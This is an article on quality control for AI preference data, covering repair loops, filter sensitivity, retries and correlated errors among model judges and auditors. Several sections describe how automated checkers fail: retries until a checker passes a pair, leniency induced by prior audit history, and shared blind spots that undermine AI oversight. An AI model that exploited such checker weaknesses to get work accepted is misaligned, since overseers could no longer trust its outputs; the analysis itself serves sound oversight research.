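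Reducing damage can also lower the limit more than improving the repairs does. Raising *f* from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the limit from 7.7% to 5.3%, while halving *b* instead lowers it to 4.0%.

A check before each pass reduces damage by keeping most sound items away from the repair model. Suppose the check flags 80% of defective items and 10% of sound ones. A defective item now has a 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 chance of being fixed in each pass, and a sound one has a 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 chance of being broken. The long-run share of defective items falls to 1.0%.

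This is optimistic, because it assumes that the check has an independent 80% chance of catching each defect on every pass. A model that misses a subtle factual error once will probably miss it again. If the check always misses the same fifth of the defects, a dataset that starts with 40% of its items defective will still have 8% defective after any number of passes, since those items never reach the repair model. The unchanged questions in RealCompanion fit this pattern. Repeated attempts also give a fallible checker more chances to accept a bad repair.

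The rates can change from pass to pass. Items with easy faults leave the loop first, so *f* is likely to fall, and later passes would then achieve even less than the table shows.

### How often repairs fix and break things

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models use feedback by giving them several attempts at a task, usually five, with comments after each failure. The tasks included coding and following long lists of instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared 842 revisions with the feedback that prompted them, and found that 44% addressed all of it, 34% some of it and 22% none. A second model assigned the same category to 80% of a sample of these revisions.

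On coding tasks, 48% of the revisions by Qwen3 Coder Flash, a small coding model, were identical to the failed attempt. Comparing the old and new text, as recommended for rewriting, is therefore useful for repair too.

Revisions that dealt with all the feedback could still fail by breaking a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This was most common in tasks with many requirements. GPT-5.2 never passed one such task, which was to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. Its first attempt failed four of them, and its fourth failed only the requirement to flag damaging generalisations about groups. The fifth attempt fixed that but broke a requirement that the fourth had met, by offering to rewrite material that it should have referred to a person.

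Yen and colleagues also measured both kinds of change using five models on 30 tasks that depend on specialist instructions. They identified which requirements each first attempt had met or failed, then checked the same requirements in the best attempt.

| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements fixed | Met requirements broken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 36.5% | 2.2% |
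| Notice that it had failed | 34.4% | 1.8% |
| Critique by a model that had not seen the grading criteria | 36.8% | 2.9% |
| Critique by a model that had seen them | 73.8% | 2.1% |

A critique written without the criteria was no more useful than a fresh attempt. In a correction pipeline, the model that writes the critique should therefore see the criteria and name the one that the response fails. Being told only that its answer had failed did help one strong model, Sonnet 4.6, with coding, probably because it could find its own bugs.

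These percentages describe the best attempt and ignore damage in the others, so they are not values of *f* and *b* for a single pass. They also count requirements rather than whole items. If each requirement had an independent 2.1% chance of being broken, an item that meets 18 of them would lose at least one about 32% of the time. A long written standard therefore makes *b* larger for the item as a whole.

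The repair model also seems to need a full record of earlier attempts. Replacing that record with a summary lowered the success rate by 14.4 percentage points on a set of medical questions and by 6.1 points on the specialist tasks, but made little difference in coding. So the repair model should be given the history that the pipeline withholds from the QC and audit models.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of accumulated damage. The researchers gave models real documents from 52 professional fields and pairs of instructions, the second of which should reverse the first. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them into one in date order. If the model made no mistakes, the final ledger would match the original.

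After ten of these round trips (20 edits), the three strongest models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The average across all 19 models was 50%. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits for four models, the documents kept getting worse, though more slowly. In terms of the two-rate model, the edits could only do damage because the original documents had no defects to fix.

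About 80% of that damage came from a few bad round trips, in each of which a document lost at least 10 points out of 100. Many others left the text almost intact. This helps a repair loop, because a sudden large loss is easier to detect than many small ones. The loop can compare each repaired response with the previous version and investigate any large change that the fault note does not explain. It can also return to the best earlier version after a bad repair, so that the next attempt does not start from damaged text.

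The 25% figure probably overstates the damage in preference data, because reorganising a ledger is harder than correcting a sentence and the documents were longer than most responses. With documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.4 preserved 97.3% of the content after two edits and 91.4% after 20. Models are also improving quickly. Over 20 edits of the standard documents, GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%.

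### Whether a different model repairs better

A pipeline can send a failed item back to the model that wrote it or to another one. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both options on 116 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final program, which could be the original draft if that was correct. Hidden tests determined whether the final program worked.

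Their counts give both rates directly. The last column applies the formula *b*/(*b* + *f*) to those rates.

| Writer and reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Failure rate before and after | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 28.4% to 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 28.4% to 15.5% | 10.2% |
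| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 8.6% to 17.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 8.6% to 8.6% | 8.6% |

Claude's reviews improved Codex's drafts somewhat more than Codex's own reviews did. But when Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, the failure rate doubled, while Claude's reviews of its own drafts made no overall difference. These estimates are rough, especially for Claude's drafts, because only ten of them failed.

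Xiang and colleagues caution that their experiment can't fully separate the effect of who reviewed whom from the gap in the models' programming ability. Claude was the better programmer to begin with, so a reviewer had little to fix in its drafts and could easily break working code, while Codex's drafts had plenty of room for improvement. They also cite earlier research in which the largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's code. The results therefore support choosing a capable repair model more than they support choosing one just because it differs from the model that wrote the draft.

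How a reviewer edits may also matter. In the cases they read, Xiang and colleagues found that harmful reviews tended to replace a working approach with a new one, while helpful reviews kept the draft's structure and fixed one part. They did not count how often this happened. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether a change is needed before it writes anything, and to keep the existing structure when in doubt. A repair prompt for preference data could include both instructions, since a response that the check wrongly flags is not damaged if the repair model returns it unchanged.

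Switching to another model may also help when the first keeps repeating a fault. One of Yen and colleagues' tasks required an adviser on side jobs to decline an off-topic question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered the question in all five attempts and changed only the job it recommended. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a failure, and each model started from its own first answer, so the example doesn't show how often switching would work. But it suggests switching when the same fault returns, before the attempt limit is reached.

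A team can measure *f* and *b* for a second repair model before adding it by running the model on items that people have already judged. These must include sound items, because breakage can't be measured on defective items alone. With 200 sound items and a true breakage rate of 5%, the estimated breakage rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

### Items that repair cannot fix

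*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower success rate than the HEART-Bench team achieved. The paper audits SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training coding agents. An agent earns a reward when its solution passes hidden tests, but some tests reject correct solutions for lacking a detail that the task never mentions, such as the name of a private function.

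The repair adds the missing requirement to the task description. Two models then check that the addition does not reveal the solution, and the repaired task goes through the full audit again. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 (31%) passed both stages, and the team removed the other 404 tasks.

Many of the faults in HEART-Bench were matters of style and length, and the repairs were checked with text rules and model judgments. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, models wrote alternative solutions and ran the tests on them to see whether any reasonable solution would fail. HEART-Bench's 96% success rate therefore does not mean that its repair model was three times as good as the audit's. A high rate can reflect easy faults or a lenient check, so developers should report the rate separately for each type of defect and explain how the check works.

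Zhang and colleagues also tested the accepted repairs directly, which gives better evidence that they worked than a second verdict would. They had a model try each task eight times before the repairs and eight times after. Successes per repaired task rose by an average of 2.1, while the average for unchanged tasks stayed the same. Adding a single sentence to one task raised its successes from zero to seven.

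Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original ones. This is weak evidence that repair helps, because only 42 of the 512 training tasks had a repaired description. The gain came mostly from replacing flawed tasks with sound ones.

Removing items can change what a dataset covers. Tasks that the model never solved made up 54% of the screened original pool but only 13% of the audited release. Much of this change is desirable, since many of those tasks had faulty tests and some became solvable after repair. In preference data, however, the pairs that keep failing may be concentrated in difficult subjects such as medicine or law, and deleting them would leave fewer training examples in those subjects. Comparing the subjects of deleted and accepted pairs would show whether this had happened.

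When few items are left, human review is practical. Zheng and colleagues deleted the 23 POLAR-Bench samples whose source documents still failed after repair. Peng and colleagues instead sent their 74 remaining memories to experts and kept them all. The experts also identified three false alarms, which would have counted as defects if they had been deleted automatically.

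## The quality-control filter

After rewriting and repair, the QC model accepts or rejects each pair before it enters the dataset. It can wrongly accept a defective pair, which then goes into training, or wrongly reject a sound one, which shrinks the dataset or sends the pair for an unnecessary repair. The rates of these two errors and the share of defective pairs before filtering determine how clean the accepted data are.

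### What the QC model checks

The most basic check compares each response with the written standard, one criterion at a time. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) built training examples for AI agents that delegate work to other agents. The model GLM-5.2 checked each of 4,413 recorded attempts for four faults, including incomplete results and access to protected files. Only the 2,871 attempts with none of these faults stayed in the dataset.

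If the QC model rejects a response for failing any one criterion, each added criterion makes it more likely to reject a sound response. With ten criteria and an independent 2% chance of a false alarm on each, it would reject about 18% of sound responses.

The QC model also checks whether the "chosen" and "rejected" labels are the right way round. In one method from *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of ways to clean preference data, GPT-4o scores both responses, and the label counts as wrong if the rejected response scores higher. The pipeline then deletes the pair or swaps its labels. GPT-4o sees the two responses in random order, because judge models often favour one position. This stops the bias from pushing all the labels in one direction. Individual verdicts can still depend on position, and scoring each pair again with the responses swapped shows which ones are affected.

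Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (*Towards Spec Learning*, 2026) measured how often such verdicts match existing labels. They turned preference pairs into written instructions for a model and needed a judge to compare the results, so they tested GLM-5.1 on a few labelled pairs. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval calculated from their counts.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Agreement with label | 95% interval |
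|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20 | 70% | 48.1–85.5% |
| Common misconceptions | 20 | 60% | 38.7–78.1% |
| Technical questions | 40 | 65% | 49.5–77.9% |

Krishnan and colleagues describe all three results as clearly above chance, but each interval includes 50%, the agreement expected by chance. The 80 pairs together show 65% agreement, with an interval of 54% to 75%, which excludes 50%.

In a larger test in the same paper, agreement varied widely by subject. On 300 pairs from each dataset, a judge agreed with 98% of the labels for code with planted bugs, 92% for psychotherapy responses, 74% for technical questions and 45% for secure and vulnerable code. Written principles raised the judge's agreement to 66.7% on the security pairs but lowered it to 69% on technical questions. A team should therefore measure its QC model separately on each kind of defect, and check whether its rubric helps.

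GLM-5.1 also gave no usable verdict on about 70% of the psychotherapy pairs in the main evaluation. A pipeline needs a rule for missing verdicts, and sending those pairs to another checker is safer than letting them pass.

The QC model can also check whether a rewritten response is faithful to its source. In *PeerReveal* (2026), a study of detecting AI-written peer reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared 1,810 AI-rewritten reviews with the human originals and judged 91.2% of them faithful. 99.5% of the rewrites kept the reviewer's overall judgement, and most of the unfaithful ones had dropped a detail such as a citation. A QC model that compared only the conclusions would have missed these omissions.

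This check requires the source itself. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes repairs guided by reports from a judge that lacked necessary information. On a benchmark of 1,080 responses to detailed instructions, these repairs fixed 28 requirements and broke 66.

### How many defects get through

Let *d* be the share of pairs that are defective before filtering, *s* the QC model's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. The model accepts a share *d*(1 − *s*) of all pairs despite their defects, and a share (1 − *d*)*c* that are sound. The residual defect rate *r* is the defective part of everything it accepts:

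$$r=\frac{d\,(1-s)}{d\,(1-s)+(1-d)\,c}$$

Take 10,000 rewritten pairs, of which 20% are defective, and a filter with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Sound | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Total | 7,600 | 2,400 | 10,000 |

The filter accepts 7,600 pairs, and 400 of them (5.3%) are defective. It also rejects 800 sound pairs, a third of everything it flags.

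The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of defective pairs for each sound one. Filtering multiplies the odds by (1 − *s*)/*c*, which is 0.2/0.9 or about 0.22 here. The same filter leaves 1.2% of pairs defective if 5% were defective before filtering, and 12.9% if 40% were. So a low defect rate after filtering can come from either good rewriting or good filtering.

Sensitivity affects the residual rate more than specificity does. Raising sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the odds that a kept pair is flawed, while raising specificity from 0.9 to 1 reduces those odds by only a tenth. Specificity mainly determines how many sound pairs the filter keeps.

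*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, reports error rates for two models that check mathematical answers. *VisionFoundry* (2026) reports them for a filter on synthetic images, based on an audit of 140 candidates. The last two columns show the result of applying each pair of rates to a dataset that starts with 20% defective examples.

| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share accepted | Residual defect rate |
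|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language model, maths | 66.4% | 83.8% | 73.8% | 9.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, maths | 98.0% | 60.8% | 49.0% | 0.8% |
| Image filter | 96.8% | 90.8% | 73.3% | 0.9% |

None of these checkers judged preference pairs, so the table illustrates the trade-off but can't be used to predict how well a checker would perform on them. The image filter was tested on only 31 faulty candidates and caught 30, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 84%.

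A sample with too many rejected items can overstate a filter's sensitivity, the share of faulty items it catches. For *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for document search, eight researchers checked 240 of one filter's decisions and found that it had caught 69 of 77 faulty items, or 89.6%. But the sample contained equal numbers of passed and rejected items. If the filter normally passes 80% of items, the same findings imply a sensitivity of only 68%, because the sample under-represents passed items, which include all the faulty ones the filter missed. The share of passed items that were faulty, 8 of 120 or 6.7%, does not depend on the sample's mix of passed and rejected items.

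### Thresholds and panels

Many QC models return a score or a confidence level, and the pipeline accepts pairs above a threshold. A higher threshold catches more defects but also rejects more sound pairs. The threshold is useful only if the score separates sound pairs from defective ones, and a model's stated confidence often doesn't. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models chose the more relevant of two passages, then chose again with the order swapped. In about 75% of the cases where the choice flipped, their confidence was above 0.95 both times.

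A threshold can also become outdated when the rewriter changes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared wrong maths answers from a large and a small Llama model. For 16 of 19 scoring models, more of the large model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold than of the small model's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A team that switches to a stronger rewriter should therefore recalibrate its filter, since the old threshold may let more errors through.

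Requiring several models to agree also makes the filter stricter. Ant Group's Sing Team did this in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for detecting unsafe text while a model is still writing it. To build a benchmark, the team sampled labelled conversations from existing safety datasets. Qwen3-235B-A22B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6 each checked every label, and the team kept a conversation only if all three accepted its label. This removes ambiguous conversations as well as mislabelled ones, so the benchmark may contain fewer hard cases than real use.

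For some of its training data, the team discarded a sample if the models disagreed about whether it was safe. If they disagreed only about the type of risk, the team could keep the sample after a targeted review. A preference pipeline could likewise discard a pair if the models disagree about which response is better, and review it if they disagree only about one criterion.

The next table shows what a panel of three judges could achieve in the 10,000-pair example if each judge had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and their errors were independent.

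| Rule | Pairs accepted | Defective | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 7,600 | 400 | 5.3% |
| At least two of three accept | 7,984 | 208 | 2.6% |
| All three accept | 5,848 | 16 | 0.3% |

Real panels do much worse because models tend to accept the same wrong answers. In Iyengar's maths data, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Iyengar also found that majority voting over nine verdicts accepted slightly more wrong maths answers than a single verdict did (53.4% against 50.7%), although voting helped on a set of science questions.

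Requiring unanimity still makes a panel stricter. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three inexpensive models graded 1,000 proofs. When one vote against was enough to reject a proof, 14.5% of the accepted proofs were bad, compared with 25.6% under majority voting. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than the roughly tenfold reduction in the residual defect rate between the same two rules in the table. The stricter rule also lowered the share of good proofs accepted from 91.2% to 77.7%.

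If a filter requires its judges to be unanimous, adding judges eventually makes it reject too many sound items. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested every such panel of up to six models on 492 database queries, using the queries' actual results to decide which were correct. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries, but also fewer correct ones. Panels with models that were weaker at programming also tended to do worse.

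### Repairing the rejected pairs

In the 10,000-pair example, the filter flagged 2,400 pairs. Suppose a repair model works on each once, fixing a defective pair with probability *f* = 0.6 and making a sound one defective with probability *b* = 0.05. The same filter then checks all 2,400 pairs again.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged pairs | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| After repair | 680 | 1,720 | 2,400 |
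| Accepted on the second check | 136 | 1,548 | 1,684 |
| Accepted on the first check | 400 | 7,200 | 7,600 |
| Final dataset | 536 | 8,748 | 9,284 |

Repair adds 1,684 pairs to the dataset but raises the residual defect rate from 5.3% to 5.8%. Of the repaired pairs that are accepted, 8.1% are defective, because 28% of repaired pairs are still defective when they reach the second check, compared with 20% of all pairs at the first check. The repair model would have to fix 72.5% of the defective pairs for the repaired ones to be as clean as the rest.

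The calculation assumes that the QC model's second verdict on a pair is independent of its first. In practice, the model is likely to flag an unfixed defect again and to repeat a false alarm. Suppose it always repeats its verdict on a pair whose status has not changed, and makes a new, independent judgment on fixed and newly broken pairs. It then accepts 864 fixed pairs and 8 newly broken ones. The final dataset has 8,472 pairs, of which 4.8% are defective, so repair now lowers the defect rate slightly.

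A real filter will probably fall between these extremes. The log should record whether each pair passed before or after repair, so the team can compare the two groups. If the repaired pairs are much worse, they may need a stricter check.

### Retrying until a pair passes

If each check has a sensitivity of 0.8, an unfixable pair has a 20% chance of passing it. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that the pair passes at least one of three checks is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of preference training for mathematics, uses the same kind of formula for repeated sampling.

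The independence assumption matters here too. Iyengar models repeated verdicts by giving each item its own probability of passing, which stays the same from one check to the next. The checker can then catch some defects consistently and miss others repeatedly. The middle column below uses this model with an average passing probability of 20% and moderately strong correlation between verdicts on the same item (a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.8).

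| Checks | Independent verdicts | Partly repeated verdicts | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 33% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 46% | 20% |

Judge models differ widely in how often they give the same verdict when they check the same text again. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave 97.3% of responses the same score on all three runs. On a different task in *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, as Llama-3-8B was on mathematical answers, where its scores barely correlated with human ratings. In a repair loop, the text changes between checks, so even a very consistent judge may change its verdict on a defect that the repair model has only reworded.

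A high pass rate at the end of a loop is therefore weak evidence of quality. In *PolicyMem* (2026), a model rewrote unsafe responses until a safety checker accepted them. The checker accepted 99.1% after one rewrite and at least 99.9% within three, but separate judges rated only about 77% of the rewrites good overall. The other 23% were not necessarily unsafe, because the judges also considered helpfulness and whether the rewrite kept the original information. Still, the gap shows how much a loop can miss when its checker covers only part of the standard.

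Following a judge's scores can make the text less accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model extracted tables from documents and revised its output over eight rounds, using a judge's scores as a guide. In a set of financial tables, 41.6% ended up less accurate and 23.9% more accurate. In a second set, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

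These risks are reasons to set a low limit on attempts and a clear rule for the pairs that reach it. For example, *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, pairs each good answer with one that contains a planted error, and a filter required the error to be subtle. After up to three further attempts, 431 of the 2,092 items still failed. One of the researchers read all 431, confirmed that the errors were present and correctly labelled, and kept the items with a warning flag. Automatic deletion would have removed 254 examples of one type of error, the critical omission.

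A fresh checker that reads only the final version, once, can reduce the effect of retries. In the example with independent verdicts, 49% of unfixable pairs get through within three checks. A fresh checker with the same sensitivity and independent errors would cut that to just under 10%, while rejecting a tenth of the sound pairs. Its rejections must not go back into the loop, because further attempts would give the defects more chances to get through.

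### Combining a model with a program

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports how many items each check removed, though its data are worked answers to optimisation problems, such as how to route deliveries, rather than preference pairs. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute had one model, the cleaner, repair 10,000 answers and add a short checklist to their reasoning. A reviewer model then accepted or rejected each repaired answer. Finally, a program ran the code and checked its format.

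| Check | Answers stopped | Answers left |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer model | 826 | 9,174 |
| Running the code and checking its format | 293 | 8,881 |

The reviewer was given the problem, the original answer and the repaired one, but not the cleaner's reasoning. In one case, the cleaner accidentally changed a transport cost from 2 to 3 in the written description, while the code still used 2. The cleaner reported only formatting changes, with a confidence of 0.95. The reviewer caught the mismatch, also with a confidence of 0.95, so a confidence threshold would not have shown which model was right.

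If all 1,119 stopped answers were defective, the reviewer caught at most 74% of the defective answers. The true figure is lower if some of its 826 rejections were false alarms or if defects remain in the final 8,881 answers, and the team reports neither number. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the reviewer could not run the code. This limitation is also the reason to use a program for any part of the standard it can check, such as word limits, required fields or calculations.

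However, a program cannot replace the model. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) used the opposite order to select programming tasks for training agents. An automated check accepted 84.7% of the tasks, and a judge model then accepted only 42% of those. The judge rejected most of the others because their tests were too loose or too strict, which running the tests had not revealed.

### What the checker has already seen

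The four-stage pipeline withholds the repair history from the QC model, because seeing it could make the model more lenient. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* measured this effect with mathematical solutions that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Before judging a solution, each model saw a completed exchange in which it had audited and repaired a different solution. The request to judge the new solution was identical in every condition.

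The researchers tested three models with five wordings of the instructions. They used five comparison exchanges to find out which part of the history mattered:

- an unrelated exchange of the same length
- an audit with no repair
- an audit followed by a restatement of its findings
- an audit and repair of a solution with a real error
- an audit of a solution with a real error, followed by a restatement

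The audit and repair lowered the false alarm rate more than the unrelated exchange did in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points, so the longer prompt alone does not explain the effect. Both the audit and the repair contributed, but their importance varied by model. For one model, Ministral-3-14B, an exchange that found a real error reduced false alarms even further, which is evidence that the models were not just repeating an earlier verdict of "correct".

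The next table compares judgments made with and without history, for the main wording. The last column applies the residual defect formula to a dataset that starts out 20% defective.

| Model | Sound solutions flagged | Faulty solutions flagged | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% to 15.7% | 90.8% to 90.5% | 2.7% to 2.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% to 19.7% | 90.1% to 88.5% | 3.1% to 3.5% |
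| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% to 62.6% | 96.9% to 95.7% | 2.4% to 2.8% |

This extra leniency did not detectably improve the models' ability to tell sound solutions from faulty ones. The experiment was less sensitive to that kind of improvement, so a small one is possible. The shift still raised the average of the two accuracy rates, because false alarms fell more than detections did. The researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and found that 41 were wrong, so losing some of them did no harm. But for two of the three models, a filter would also have let a slightly larger share of defects into the data.

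With step-by-step reasoning turned on, the two Qwen models started with a much lower false-alarm rate, about 6%, and the history lowered it by just over one percentage point. Average accuracy no longer clearly improved. The main results exclude two Gemma models that had not responded to wording changes in an earlier test, and one of them showed the opposite effect. All the models were open-weight, so closed models may respond differently.

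A team that wants fewer false alarms can lower the threshold and measure how many more defects get through. If the repair history stays in the prompt, the threshold may shift without anyone noticing, and by a different amount for each model.

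## Why the auditor should be a different model

The audit model reads only pairs that the QC model has accepted, so any defect left in them is one that the QC model missed. If the two models tend to overlook the same faults, the audit model will miss most of those defects too, and the dataset will look cleaner than it is.

### How shared misses weaken an audit

Let *m*₁ be the share of defective pairs that the QC model misses, *m*₂ the share that the audit model misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. If knowing what one model missed tells you nothing about the other, ρ is 0. If they have equal miss rates and miss exactly the same pairs, ρ is 1. The share of defective pairs that both miss is:

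$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each model misses 20% of defects and their errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of defects get past both. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.16 = 8 percentage points, for a total of 12%.

Out of every 100 defective pairs, the QC model lets 20 through. If the two models' errors are independent, the auditor misses 4 of those 20 and catches 16, or 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it misses 12 and catches 8, or 40%. Its measured sensitivity on ordinary defective pairs would still be 80%, which would overstate how well it works on accepted pairs. When both models have the same sensitivity *s*, the auditor's sensitivity to the defects that got past the QC model is *s*(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation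 between their errors.

In the earlier 10,000-pair example, the QC model accepted 7,600 pairs, of which 400 (5.3%) were defective. An auditor that read them all and raised no false alarms would report a defect rate of 4.2% if its errors were independent of the QC model's, but only 2.1% if the correlation was 0.5. In the correlated case, it would catch only 40% of the 400 defects, and any correction for missed defects (discussed in the next section) would have to use that rate.

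Published studies usually measure the correlation between judges' errors of every kind, including false alarms. That correlation is still a reasonable estimate of ρ for inverted pairs, because a judge that picks the worse response without seeing the labels makes the same mistake whichever response is labelled "chosen". If the label is inverted, that mistake is a miss. The estimate is less useful for other defects, such as an invented fact in the chosen response.

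### What each kind of separation removes

A team can separate the auditor from the QC model in several ways, and each removes a different source of shared error.

| What differs | Shared error it can remove | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Mistakes caused by the wording or by misleading material in the prompt | The model's gaps in knowledge and its habits |
| Session | Chance variation between answers, and the influence of earlier text | The same gaps and habits |
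| Model | Faults specific to one model | Faults from the developer's data and training methods |
| Developer | Faults specific to one developer's data and methods | Faults from public text and common training methods |
| Access to earlier verdicts | The influence of those verdicts | Everything the models learned in training |

A new session of the same model catches few of the defects that the first session missed. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) repeatedly sampled verdicts from the same judges on LLMBar, a set of response pairs designed to mislead them. The correlation between repeated errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. With a correlation of 0.95, a second session of a checker that catches 80% of defects would catch only 4% of those the first session missed. With a correlation of 0.7, it would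 catch 24%.

Agreement between two sessions is therefore weak evidence that either is right. In *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of software repairs, GPT-5.6-luna audited 73 sets of rules that the researchers had written for deciding whether a repaired program still worked. Two blind audits of each set agreed on 91% of items, and the combined results faulted 20 sets as too strict. Three people then reviewed 40 of the sets for strictness. They upheld none of the model's 11 complaints about those sets, and most of them judged one set too strict that the model had not flagged. One reviewer had helped write the rules, so the review was not fully independent.

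Changing the prompt can remove a specific fault without making the model a good checker. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examines GPT-4o-mini as a judge of database queries. In a sample weighted towards disputed cases, the model wrongly rejected 77% of the sound queries. It often mistook unusual grade codes in a preview of the results for errors. Removing the preview from the prompt cut wrongful rejections to 7%, but the share of faulty queries that the model missed rose from 14% to 60%.

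Using a different model as the auditor helps more than using another copy of the same model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), two copies of a Qwen judge that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. All of these were small open-weight models, and the benefit was much smaller for stronger models.

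### Errors that different developers' models share

Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56. If one of them were the QC model and another the auditor, the auditor would catch about 40% of the inverted pairs that the QC model had accepted. The correlation's 95% interval is 0.42 to 0.68, which gives a range of 29% to 53% for the share caught.

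Choosing a different developer did not help in this test. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a small benefit from using models from different developers, in a much larger comparison. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. Having the same developer raised this rate by about 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and by about 7 on a second. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they had different developers and designs. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they can't replace ρ in the formula.

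Different models' mistakes may be becoming more alike as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared those from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in models acting as judges. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, and some questions were ambiguous, so a few of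 these errors may be defensible. But Kohli found a similar lack of independence on preference pairs.

Even a different kind of model can repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the errors in which Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Part of this overlap may come from the human labels, because Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people did on most of the graded tests.

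Software engineers have faced a similar problem. Some critical systems run several programs written separately from one specification, on the theory that they will rarely fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that theory by having students at two universities write 27 versions of a program and running each on a million inputs. Individual programs rarely failed, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A likely reason is that some parts of the problem were harder, so different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

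Difficulty seems to explain less of the overlap between language models. In Kohli's main test, the nine-model panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been. How much people disagreed about the questions explained only 7% of this gap, or 13.5% when the questions were grouped more finely. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each RewardBench pair was for the small open-weight models, and the correlation between the leading models barely changed. Neither result rules out difficulty as a cause, since some items may be hard for strong models but not for people or small models.

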